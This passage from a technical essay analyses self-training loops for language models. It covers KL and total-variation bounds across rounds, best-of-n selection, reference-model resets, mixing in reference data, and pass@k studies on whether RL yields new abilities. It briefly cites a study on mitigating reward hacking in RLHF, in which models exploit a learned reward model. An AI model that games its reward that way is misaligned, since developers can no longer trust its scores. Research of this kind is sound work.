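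For a base model *p*<sub>0</sub> and the models *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> that follow it, the exact relation is

KL(*p*<sub>2</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>0</sub>) = KL(*p*<sub>2</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>1</sub>) + E<sub>*y*∼*p*<sub>2</sub></sub>[log(*p*<sub>1</sub>(*y*) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*))]

The last term differs from the first round's KL divergence only in averaging over the outputs of *p*<sub>2</sub> rather than *p*<sub>1</sub>. In the example, the first round made the bad output ten million times more likely, a log ratio of 16.1. This added little to that round's KL divergence because the model still gave the bad output only 1% of the time. The second round made the bad output ten times as common, so the same log ratio counts ten times as much in the last term.

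The effect of picking the best of several samples compounds over rounds. If the developers draw four outputs from a model that already produces best-of-four outputs, each output is already the best of four, so the best of them is the best of 16. Five exact rounds of best-of-four therefore amount to best-of-1,024. Like the formula for best-of-*n*, the table assumes that there are no ties and that outputs almost never repeat.

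| Rounds of best-of-four | Equivalent to best of | Total variation: sum of rounds | Total variation: actual | KL (nats): sum of rounds | KL (nats): actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.27 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 64 | 1.42 | 0.92 | 1.91 | 3.17 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 2.36 | 0.99 | 3.18 | 5.93 |

The sum of the per-round total variation distances is always a valid upper limit on the total variation distance from the base model, but it is useless from the third round on. The sum of the per-round KL divergences is lower than the actual KL divergence from the base model from the second round on, because each later round adds almost 1.39 nats to that divergence but diverges from the previous model by only 0.64 nats.

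Two ways of combining rounds are safe. The first uses the largest density ratio, whose logarithm is never smaller than the KL divergence. Five rounds with a largest ratio of 4 give a limit of 5 × log 4, or 6.93 nats, which is not far above the true 5.93. The second uses Pinsker's inequality to convert each round's KL divergence into a limit on total variation, then adds those limits. The result is valid but weak. At 0.005 nats per round, the inequality allows a total variation of 0.05 per round, so the sum again reaches 1 after 20 rounds.

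Exact yes-or-no filters are an exception, since their KL divergences do add up. Such a filter gives every surviving output the same log ratio, so the average is the same whichever model's outputs it is taken over. Someone who tested the arithmetic only on these filters would wrongly conclude that KL divergences always add up.

### Where repeated selection ends

A per-round limit restricts how fast training can move the model away from the human demonstrations, but where the model stops depends on which outputs the filter tends to keep.

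*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which people choose among outputs. Its motivating example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. Users enlarge their favourite, and the enlarged pictures end up in a public dataset that developers can use to train the next model.

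In the mathematical version, the model produces *K* independent outputs *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*K*</sub>, and a person picks *x*<sub>*k*</sub> with probability

e<sup>*r*(*x*<sub>*k*</sub>)</sup> / (e<sup>*r*(*x*<sub>1</sub>)</sup> + … + e<sup>*r*(*x*<sub>*K*</sub>)</sup>)

Here *r* is a reward that measures how much people like an output. When two outputs are compared, one with a reward 1 higher is e (about 2.7) times as likely to win as the other. The next model reproduces the distribution of the winners exactly.

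An output can be selected only if it appears among the *K* samples drawn, and it has *K* chances to appear. Its probability therefore grows by a factor of at most *K* in one round. With *K* = 4, this limit allows growth by a factor of about a trillion over 20 rounds.

When *K* is very large, each round multiplies every output's probability by e<sup>*r*(*x*)</sup> and rescales the results to add up to 1, so *t* rounds multiply it by e<sup>*t r*(*x*)</sup> and rescale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, and the optimal model is proportional to *p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) e<sup>*r*(*x*)/β</sup>. So *t* rounds of selection give the same result as solving that problem exactly with β = 1/*t*. After 20 rounds, the effective penalty is a twentieth of what it was after one, even though no setting has changed.

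How fast the reward rises depends on how much it still varies. If *r*\* is the highest reward that the base model's outputs reach, Ferbach and colleagues prove that

E<sub>*t*+1</sub>[e<sup>*r*</sup>] ≥ E<sub>*t*</sub>[e<sup>*r*</sup>] + ((*K* − 1)/*K*) × Var<sub>*t*</sub>[e<sup>*r*</sup>] / e<sup>*r*\*</sup>

where E<sub>*t*</sub> and Var<sub>*t*</sub> are the average and variance over the outputs of the model after *t* rounds. Suppose right answers have a reward of 1, wrong answers have a reward of 0, and *K* is 4. When 25% of answers are right, the guaranteed gain in the average of e<sup>*r*</sup> is 0.15. When 99% are right, it is 0.008. Progress stops only when all outputs have the same reward, which makes precise harsimony's remark that a loop stops improving once the filter rates every story equally good.

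Ferbach and colleagues also prove that, as the rounds continue, the model approaches the base model restricted to its highest-reward outputs, provided the base model gives those outputs some probability. An exact yes-or-no filter that accepted only the top-rated outputs would produce the same distribution. If the base model produces these outputs with probability *a*, the final KL divergence from the base model is log(1/*a*), which does not depend on *K*. Offering people fewer choices slows the loop down but does not change the final model.

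In the running example, if people only care whether the answer is right, the loop ends where one round with an exact verifier would, 1.39 nats from the base model, and it goes no further however many rounds are run.

Now suppose people like the unusual method slightly more, so its reward is 1.1 instead of 1. The table shows the loop for very large *K*.

| Rounds | Wrong answer | Standard method | Unusual method | KL from base (nats) | Sum of the rounds' own KLs (nats) |
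|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 24% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 52% | 46% | 2% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 2% | 92% | 6% | 1.28 | 0.35 |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 1.42 | 0.36 |
| 32 | Under 0.1% | 49% | 51% | 2.34 | 0.38 |
| 100 | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 4.59 | 0.41 |

After ten rounds, nearly all answers are right, and no later round has a KL divergence much above a thousandth of a nat. Over the next 90 rounds, though, a preference too small to notice in any one round leads the model to abandon the method it had used 90% of the time, and its distance from the base model more than triples. The KL divergences of those 90 rounds add up to about 0.045 nats.

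The final distance can be large. It is 13.8 nats if the top-rated outputs have a combined probability of one in a million under the base model. If there is always a better-rated output to find, as in the best-of-four calculation, the distance has no limit. Real loops stop earlier because they train on finite samples and can't select an output that was never sampled.

### Moving the reference model

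In every round, a KL penalty towards a fixed reference model discourages the model from moving far from that reference. But some developers replace the reference with a recent copy of the model, a step called a reference reset, and departures can then add up across rounds again.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes such a run, which took about 16,000 GPU-hours on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. As training went on, the KL penalty came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. The developers therefore reset the reference model and the optimiser's state whenever validation scores fell or levelled off. After the first reset, scores kept improving with no other change to the setup. The resets were meant to stop the penalty from blocking what NVIDIA calls "beneficial divergence from the base model", so NVIDIA did not intend to limit the total distance from that model.

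*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect of the penalty after several resets. The best model for one stage gives each response a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times e<sup>*r*/β</sup>. If that model becomes the next reference, the second stage multiplies by the same factor again. After *k* stages, the probability is proportional to the original model's probability times e<sup>*kr*/β</sup>, the same result as a single run with a penalty of β/*k*. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated selection, with stages in place of rounds. It assumes that every stage reaches its optimum.

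Reporting only the penalty strength can therefore mislead readers. For one small model, Ackermann and colleagues tried penalties between 0.03 and 0.08 without resets and between 0.2 and 0.4 with them. The penalty was several times as strong at any moment in the runs with resets, but in theory five stages at 0.3 are equivalent to one run at 0.06.

Their experiments show that the two are not equivalent in practice. The models were trained to summarise Reddit posts. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and the developers used its preferences to train a separate reward model, which supplied the training reward. In theory, a run with resets and a penalty of 0.3 should have caught up with a run without resets and a penalty of 0.06 after about five stages. The training reward was similar by then, but the gold model scored the run with resets much higher. In three of the four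 models they tested, resets raised the share of summaries that beat the reference, from 62.2% to 78.1% for the smaller Pythia model, from 68.5% to 76.4% for the larger one, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for the smaller Qwen model. The larger Qwen model went from 82.5% to 82.0%.

No constant penalty matched the resets. A penalty that weakened in steps while the reference stayed fixed did better than a constant one, but not as well as the resets. Ackermann and colleagues think that training for long enough in each stage leads the model to regions where small changes in its weights barely affect the reward, and that the reward model is more accurate there. The next stage would then start in such a region, and the penalty would keep the model near it. On a second task, following general instructions, resets beat an ordinary penalty for only one of three model sizes.

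*CRISP* (2026) shows that the timing of the updates matters a lot. The method trains a model to reason more briefly. The teacher is a copy of the model instructed to be concise, and the student learns to give similar answers without the instruction. Every *M* training steps, the student's weights replace the teacher's. Between replacements, the student can move only as far as the current teacher's concise answers, and each replacement moves that limit forward.

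The following results are for Qwen3-8B after 99 steps. The original model scored 95.7% on MATH-500 and 76.2% on AIME 2024.

| Steps between teacher updates | Shortening on MATH-500 | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no update yet) | 18% | 95.1% | 77.5% |
| 50 (one update) | 32% | 95.7% | 75.0% |
| 10 | 64% | Not given in the text | 49.6% |
| 1 | None (answers got longer) | 60.8% | 6.7% |

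Updating the teacher once nearly doubled how much the answers shortened. Updating it after every step made training collapse, because the target moved whenever the student did. Every version had the same kind of limit on how far the student could move from its teacher, but the outcomes ranged from slightly shorter answers to collapse.

*CRISP* also includes a proof that the student stays close to the base model in total variation. The proof sketch adds the distance from the student to the concise teacher, which the training loss limits, to the distance from the concise teacher to the base model. This works while the teacher has the original weights. Once the student has replaced the teacher, the loss only measures the distance to the newer teacher, so the argument needs another pair of terms for every update, and the sum eventually reaches 1, the maximum possible total variation.

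### Mixing in reference data

Developers can obtain a limit that holds for every round by adding data from a fixed source each time. Ferbach and colleagues analyse a loop that trains on reference data and selected outputs together. The reference data can be human demonstrations or samples from the base model. If there are λ selected outputs for each reference example, the next model is

*p*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = (*p*<sub>ref</sub> + λ *s*<sub>*t*</sub>) / (1 + λ)

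where *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the distribution of the outputs that people selected from *p*<sub>*t*</sub>. The loop starts from *p*<sub>0</sub> = *p*<sub>ref</sub>. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if λ is below 1/(*K* − 1), then after any number of rounds

KL(*p*<sub>*t*</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>ref</sub>) ≤ −log(1 − λ(*K* − 1))

For the proof, let *C* = 1/(1 − λ(*K* − 1)), and suppose no output is more than *C* times as likely under *p*<sub>*t*</sub> as under *p*<sub>ref</sub>. This is true at the start because the ratio is then 1.

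1. Selection multiplies a probability by at most *K*, so the largest ratio after the next round is at most (1 + λ*KC*)/(1 + λ), and this equals *C*.
2. The ratio therefore never exceeds *C*, and since KL divergence is an average of log ratios, it never exceeds log *C*.

With *K* = 4 and λ = 0.2, *C* is 2.5 and the limit is 0.92 nats. The largest possible ratio rises from 1 to 1.5, 1.83 and 2.06 in the first three rounds, then gradually approaches 2.5. A harmful answer that appears once in 10,000 reference outputs can therefore never appear more than once in 4,000. Without reference data, the same cap of 4 per round would allow any frequency after seven rounds.

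The condition on λ is strict because it requires selected outputs to make up less than 1/*K* of the training data. With *K* = 4, more than three-quarters of the data must come from the reference source. In the example, selected outputs make up a sixth.

Two weaker guarantees follow from the formula for the mixture, and they hold for any λ and any filter. The total variation from the reference distribution is at most the selected share, λ/(1 + λ), because the rest of the mixture is the reference distribution itself. Every output also keeps at least 1/(1 + λ) of its reference probability, so the forward KL divergence, which grows when the model loses reference behaviour, is at most log(1 + λ). If half the training data is selected, the total variation is at most 0.5, the forward KL is at most 0.69 nats, and no output can become less than half as common as it is under the reference model. But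 with *K* = 4, the density ratio of a rare output that the filter favours can double in every round, until such outputs make up nearly half of what the model produces. Keeping new behaviour rare therefore takes a large share of reference data, even though some is enough to preserve old behaviour.

The mixing that provides this guarantee can also keep the improvement small, although Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e<sup>*r*</sup> still ends up higher than in the reference data. Suppose a person in the running example always picks a right answer when one of the four is right. Without mixing, accuracy rises from 25% to 68% after one round and 99% after two. With base-model samples as the reference data and λ = 0.2, accuracy rises to 32%, then levels off at about 34%. Even if every selected answer were right, accuracy could not exceed 37.5%, because five-sixths of the data would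 still come from the base model, which is wrong three times out of four.

Human demonstrations make a better reference source if people are good at the task. If 90% of the demonstrations are right, the same mixture can reach 91.7%. Using human demonstrations also means the limits apply to the distance from people, which is what most readers of a safety claim care about. The limit again covers only the problems that have demonstrations.

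### Accumulated error in diffusion models

Ferbach and colleagues assume that training reproduces its data exactly. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies the opposite case, with no filter, where all the movement comes from training errors. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. A network estimates the direction of each small change, and errors in those estimates distort the finished images.

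In each round, a share α of the training data is fresh data from the true distribution and the rest comes from the current model. Khelifa and colleagues measure distance with the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(*p* ‖ *q*) = E<sub>*y*∼*q*</sub>[(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*) − 1)²]

which is roughly proportional to KL divergence when both are small. It is convenient here because mixing in fresh data multiplies every deviation *p*/*q* − 1 by 1 − α, and so multiplies the divergence from the true distribution by exactly (1 − α)². Training then adds a new error.

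Let ε² be the total squared error of the network's estimates along the path from noise to image. Khelifa and colleagues show that, for small errors, the divergence one round adds, measured against that round's own training data, lies between about ηε²/4 and 4ε². The factor η, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error that remains visible in the finished image, since some errors cancel out before then. They believe this is the first such lower bound for any diffusion model.

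Over many rounds, the accumulated divergence behaves like a discounted sum of the errors from each round, up to constant factors and an additive constant. An error made *m* rounds ago has weight (1 − α)<sup>2*m*</sup>, where α is the fraction of fresh data. After ten rounds, an error keeps 12% of its original weight if 10% of the data is fresh, and about a millionth if 50% is.

This formula assumes that the errors shrink fast enough for their sum over all rounds to be finite, which keeps the divergence bounded. If the errors never fall below some fixed level, the divergence can't settle at zero, whatever the share of fresh data. The proven minimum in that case is loose. With 50% fresh data, the divergence must keep returning to at least about 1/40 of ηε². With 10%, the proven minimum is only about 1/290 of ηε², although less fresh data should make the drift worse. Less fresh data did make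 it worse in an experiment with a ten-dimensional artificial distribution. After 20 rounds, samples from the model with 10% fresh data had dispersed, those with 50% had spread moderately, and those with 90% had hardly changed.

### When training is not exact

Training errors affect the ideal limits differently, and the limit on total variation is affected least. Without reference data, each round's error adds another term to the sum, so the bound stops being informative after fewer rounds. With reference data, the limit becomes the selected share plus only the latest round's error, because the fixed data are added again in every round.

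The limits on density ratios, and the KL limits that depend on them, can fail completely. Suppose a mistake in training raises an output's probability from one in a billion to one in 10,000. The density ratio is then far above any cap the filter was supposed to guarantee, but routine KL estimates tend to miss changes in outputs this rare.

Inexact training can also change which model the loop ends with. The theorem about the final model assumes that selection only reweights the base model's outputs. If inexact training produces an output that people rate above everything the base model could be expected to produce, later rounds will select for that output instead.

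Whether the new output spreads depends on how much of the training data consists of selected outputs. If people always prefer the new output and the loop trains only on best-of-four selections, its frequency nearly quadruples each round at first, reaching about a third of all outputs after six rounds and four-fifths after seven. If selected outputs are half the data, its frequency doubles each round until it approaches a half. If they are a sixth, selection multiplies its frequency by at most four-sixths, so a single slip dies away, and even a slip that recurs every round keeps the output below three in 10,000. As before, the output spreads only if selected outputs make up more than 1/*K* of the data.

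## Whether a loop can reach behaviour that human data do not contain

Selection alone only rescales the probabilities the base model already assigns to its outputs. A loop reaches new behaviour when training on some outputs also changes the probabilities of others, whether by accident or through generalisation. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, partly because they use "new" in three different senses.

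### Three senses of "new"

An output may be new in the sense that the base model gave it a probability of zero, but this criterion settles little, because models of the usual design almost never do that. Even a program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a nonzero probability, about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, of writing any given 100-token proof. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, includes the argument that RL cannot extend a model's reasoning because it never introduces token choices from outside the base model's distribution. Taken literally, that argument would also rule out AlphaGo Zero's progress, since its untrained network gave some probability to every legal move.

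An output may also count as new if the base model would not have produced it in any feasible number of samples. Researchers can test for this kind of novelty, and most of the evidence is about it.

Finally, an output may be new because no person has ever produced it. Most long texts are new in this sense, so the interesting cases are new methods and results, such as the corner variations that AlphaGo Zero found. Epoch AI, a research institute, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved open Erdős problems (questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős), so its output went beyond the human examples. Pretraining, human-written data and the computation spent on each answer could also have contributed, so this does not show that self-training was the cause.

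A loop can meet one of the last two senses without meeting the other. If a base model gives a strange, inhuman answer once in 5,000 attempts, a loop whose filter selects for that answer can make it the usual one. The trained model then does not behave like a person, even though the base model could have produced every output in the training data. Evidence that loops produce only what the base model could already produce therefore does not show that they stay close to human behaviour.

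### The case that loops stay within reach

If real training behaves roughly like an exact filter, a trained model should solve the same problems as its base model, just in fewer attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. They compared base models with versions trained by RL on checkable answers in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at *k* = 128.

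The two curves can cross because training concentrates success on fewer problems. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, while the trained model always solves one and never solves the other. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model scores 50% and the base model 5%. With 100 attempts, the trained model still scores 50%, but the base model scores 99%.

Over 450 steps of training in one run by Yue and colleagues, the share of held-out problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a set of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

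The base model does not always come out ahead. In the shorter runs where Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on the same base model, the trained models were about level with it. All six slightly beat it at pass@256 on MATH-500. On the held-out problems, three matched it or exceeded it by less than a point, and the other three fell behind by up to about two points.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned a low perplexity to the trained model's solutions, meaning that their tokens were, on average, fairly predictable under the base model. This evidence is weaker because it comes from 16 solutions to each of two problems, and because a decisive but improbable step may barely change an average over tokens. A single token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only about 1.4%.

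Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did raise the whole pass@*k* curve in their comparison. The small network could therefore learn to solve more problems, but training on its own samples had not achieved this.

### Questions gained and lost

A pass@*k* score can stay the same while the set of solved questions changes, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared each pair of models question by question. They define a model's empirical support as the set of questions for which at least one of a fixed number of samples passes the verifier. For models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, they drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples per mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 for most other questions. They drew 256 samples per question for OLMo 2.

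| Trained model | Solved by both models | Gained in training | Lost in training | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
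| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceed gains in every row. Some of these gains and losses must be due to chance. If two identical models each solve a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, there is a 46% chance that only one of them will solve it when each is sampled 8,192 times. But chance would produce as many gains as losses on average, so it does not explain a result like 36 gains against 163 losses.

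These losses also undermine the simplest argument for the leash. Wu and colleagues prove that exact reweighting towards correct answers can never lower pass@*k*, because it can only raise the chance that each sample is correct. So training that loses 163 questions must be doing something else, such as fitting a limited sample of outputs or letting changes on one problem affect another. On this evidence, these effects have mostly done harm, but the mathematics of filtering does not require that, and they could also produce gains.

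Under this definition of empirical support, Wu and colleagues count questions, not individual outputs, so their counts can miss both lost and new solutions. If training removed the unusual method in the running example, they would still count the question as solved by both models. They would also do so if training added a new method for a question that the base model could already solve.

They also compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates supplied solutions, using the same base model and dataset. At 256 samples on Minerva, the supervised model gained 28 questions and lost 18, while the RL model gained 12 and lost 34. With one attempt, however, the RL model scored higher, at 40.8% compared with 36.0%.

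### How the number of attempts changes the result

Which side the evidence supports can depend on *k*. The table gives Wu and colleagues' results for four kinds of puzzle, with the base model's score first and ProRL's second.

| Puzzle | 1 attempt | 1,024 attempts | Largest number tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0%, 18% | 48%, 100% | 100%, 100% (8,192) |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0%, 88% | 41%, 100% | 90%, 100% (4,096) |
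| Boxnet | 2%, 10% | 25%, 37% | 35%, 49% (16,384) |
| Leg counting | 4%, 28% | 40%, 30% | 40%, 30% (1,024) |

The base model solved all the dice problems within 8,192 attempts, although at 1,024 attempts half of them had appeared solvable only after training. The gap on graph colouring also seems to be closing with more attempts, but the gap on Boxnet was no smaller at 16,384 attempts than at 1,024. Boxnet is therefore the best evidence in the table that training gave the model access to new solutions.

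No number of failed samples proves that a model cannot produce a solution. If 8,192 samples contain no correct answer, the 95% upper limit on the chance of success is about one in 2,700 per attempt. Both research groups also sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and discarded the least likely tokens, so some failures may come from these settings.

### Lucky guesses and flawed reasoning

Guessing also raises scores when *k* is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A model with more varied answers benefits more from guessing, and training usually makes answers less varied. At large *k*, guessing can therefore make the base model look better than it is.

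Yue and colleagues checked in three ways whether correct answers came from lucky guesses. They tested the models on programming, where unit tests make lucky guesses unlikely. They removed 12 AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, and the curves kept their shape. They also read the models' solutions to the hardest grade-school problems they had solved. The base model produced at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. The same check on AIME covered only about six problems per model, so it is weak evidence about the hardest competition questions.

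A verifier's rare mistakes also matter more as *k* grows. If the verifier accepts one wrong answer in 10,000, a question that neither model can solve has a 56% chance of being counted as solved after 8,192 samples. Wu and colleagues mention a stricter measure by Wen and colleagues, CoT-Pass@K, which requires both the reasoning and the answer to be correct. RL looks better on that measure because it also makes correct reasoning more common.

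Formatting can bias the result in the other direction. In their puzzle tests, Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and cleaned up the answers before scoring, because the base model often gave answers in a form the verifier rejected. Without these changes, some of ProRL's apparent new abilities would have been just better formatting.

### How training can make new solutions reachable

Generalisation can help a model find solutions that never appeared in its training data. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, but it solves five-step problems of the same kind about 3% of the time. If training on correct five-step solutions raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will solve the 20-step problem about 12% of the time. An exact filter applied to each problem separately could not transfer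 this improvement from the short problems to the long one.

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) built a loop around this effect. They trained a small network from scratch on two million correct sums of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. In each round, the network answered 50,000 sums one digit longer than before, then trained on the earlier data and its own answers, which did not need filtering for this task. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although nobody had given it correct answers to sums of more than 16 digits.

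Other tasks required filtering the generated answers. When the network added numbers written in the normal order, accuracy collapsed within ten rounds unless Lee and colleagues discarded answers that were too short. With that filter, accuracy stayed above 98% up to 70 digits. For multiplication, they trained five networks separately and kept only the answers on which at least four agreed. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, the networks were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the agreed answers were right. Combining this vote with the length filter extended near-perfect accuracy from five-digit to nine-digit numbers.

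They also used mazes, in which the network had to find the shortest path between two points. The loop started with paths of up to nine steps and reached about 30 steps when three networks had to agree on each answer. Without that requirement, the training data deteriorated and the loop failed. Requiring agreement worked about as well as checking the moves against the maze.

These experiments show that a loop can solve problems far harder than those in its starting data. It is less certain whether the first network could already have produced the final solutions, because Lee and colleagues scored only its most likely answer and did not sample repeatedly. If that network got each digit of a 100-digit answer right 90% of the time, it would produce the whole answer about once in 38,000 attempts. At 50% per digit, it would need about 10³⁰ attempts. Their networks often stopped too early on longer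 problems, which suggests that the first network had little chance of producing the whole answer.

The results were not beyond human ability either, since people can add long numbers and solve mazes. The developers also chose the harder problems and increased the difficulty gradually. The approach works only if the current network can sometimes solve slightly harder problems. Lee and colleagues found that it could not do so for multiplication without written intermediate steps, so the loop had no correct solutions to those problems to train on.

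### Prolonged reinforcement learning

The NVIDIA run described earlier, in which developers repeatedly reset the reference model, used a method called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. NVIDIA trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and its average pass@1 rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

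Single-attempt scores cannot show whether the model gained access to new solutions or just became more reliable. According to Wu and colleagues, ProRL's developers argue that training can greatly extend reasoning in areas where the base model has had less practice. The question counts partly support this claim. Of the 48 questions that version 2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics. But it also lost 113 questions outside mathematics, so it lost more questions than it gained overall.

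### Combining known skills

A new solution may consist entirely of familiar parts. One explanation Wu and colleagues suggest for the gains on graph colouring and Boxnet is that the base model could often do the individual operations but seldom combine them without a mistake.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The paper represents each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. For example, (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) joins two calculations of equal size, while 3 + (5 × (7 − 2)) has one calculation nested inside another on the right. After RL, models solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training and used tree shapes they had not seen there. The models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, unbalanced ones, and remained unreliable on right-heavy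 trees.

*OMEGA* (2025) found much less transfer between mathematical skills. After RL on individual skills, models often scored above 69% on those skills, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to problems that combined them. RL did not improve accuracy on problems that required both greatest common divisors and polynomial roots. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

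The two results may differ because every Countdown puzzle uses the same few operations and has the same kind of answer. In *OMEGA*, models could combine skills only when the skills were conceptually similar and training had strengthened them enough. A model that learns in a loop to assemble longer solutions from familiar steps may therefore still fail when a problem requires two unrelated ideas, or an idea it has never tried.

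### What the 2026 tests add

Newer studies narrow the disagreement. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) used an artificial setting in which the researchers knew what the model had learned beforehand and what the evidence supported. RL taught the model a new action only after enough groups of attempts had included a success with that action. The researchers could calculate the required number of groups before training, and it held across learning rates, optimisers, model sizes and variants of GRPO.

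Direct discovery therefore takes many attempts. If an action succeeds once in a million attempts and each group contains 16 attempts, only about one group in 62,500 will include a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model gets no correct solutions to learn from on problems beyond its reach. A loop can avoid this only if it learns something useful from easier problems, as Lee and colleagues' networks did.

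*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong with its most likely answer but solved after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and a single sample was right 23.5% of the time on average. RL clearly made the model more reliable on these problems, but the test could hardly have shown a new ability, because the base model could already solve these problems fairly often. The study also found that short training mainly improved formatting and that longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

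The review of reward modelling concludes that the outcome depends on how close a task is to the limit of the base model's ability. RL makes success more reliable on tasks where the base model already succeeds, and it may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit. This fits the evidence from both sides if the limit can move as training continues. What a loop can learn in its next round depends on what the current model can sample, and after many rounds that model may sample solutions the base model could not.

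Developers can check whether a loop has reached new behaviour by running the base model on problems that the trained model solves. Suppose the trained model solves a problem half the time, while the base model fails in all 8,192 attempts. With 95% confidence, training has made success at least 1,300 times more likely, and the trained model's KL divergence from the base model on that problem is at least 3.2 nats.

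## Whether gains compound or level off

A better model solves more of the training problems, and the additional accepted solutions can make the next round of self-training more productive. Several published loops show this effect, but it seldom lasts beyond the second round.

### How a better model collects more data

Suppose the developers draw 32 samples for each problem. The supply of correct solutions then depends on the model's chance of success in a single attempt:

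| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one correct solution | Average number of correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.03 |
| 1% | 27.5% | 0.3 |
| 5% | 81% | 1.6 |
| 25% | Over 99.9% | 8 |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 29 |

If training on other problems raises the chance of solving a hard problem from 1% to 5%, that problem becomes nearly three times as likely to contribute to the next training set. A rise from 25% to 90% adds hardly any new problems, just more solutions to problems the model could already solve. Gains therefore compound only while there are problems the model can solve but rarely does, and a fixed set of problems runs out of these.

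The imbalance towards easy problems also limits compounding. If equal numbers of problems have success rates of 1%, 25% and 90%, the hardest third supplies less than 1% of the accepted solutions. Training also tends to make outputs less varied, which can reverse the feedback. If the probability of sampling a rare solution falls from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of seeing it at least once in 32 samples drops from 27.5% to 15%. With less variety, the filter has less to choose between, and the gain from selection shrinks as the variance of the reward falls.

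The feedback is visible in the training set sizes that Zhong and colleagues report. They ran ReST-EM for three rounds on Qwen2.5 models, with ten samples per problem. The average training set grew by 14%, from 44,700 examples to 51,000, and then by 5%, to 53,600. The maximum was about 72,000, the number the loop would have kept if every sampled solution had been correct.

Methods that learn from pairs of right and wrong solutions can run short of data sooner, because a problem that the model always solves yields no wrong solution to pair with a right one. In the same experiments, the average training set for one such method, iterative reasoning preference optimisation (IRPO), grew from 22,700 pairs to 27,500, then shrank to 20,500, probably for this reason.

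### A theory of the rise and the plateau

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, derive both the feedback and the levelling off from the fact that each round has a limited amount of data. In their model, a round samples *n* problems, generates one answer to each, keeps the right ones and fits a new model to them. Leaving out a small correction for chance, they prove that with high probability

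*V*<sub>*t*+1</sub> ≥ 1 − γ − *B* / √(*n* *V*<sub>*t*</sub>)

- *V*<sub>*t*</sub> is the share of answers that are right after *t* rounds.
- γ is the share of problems on which the model may do far worse than its average.
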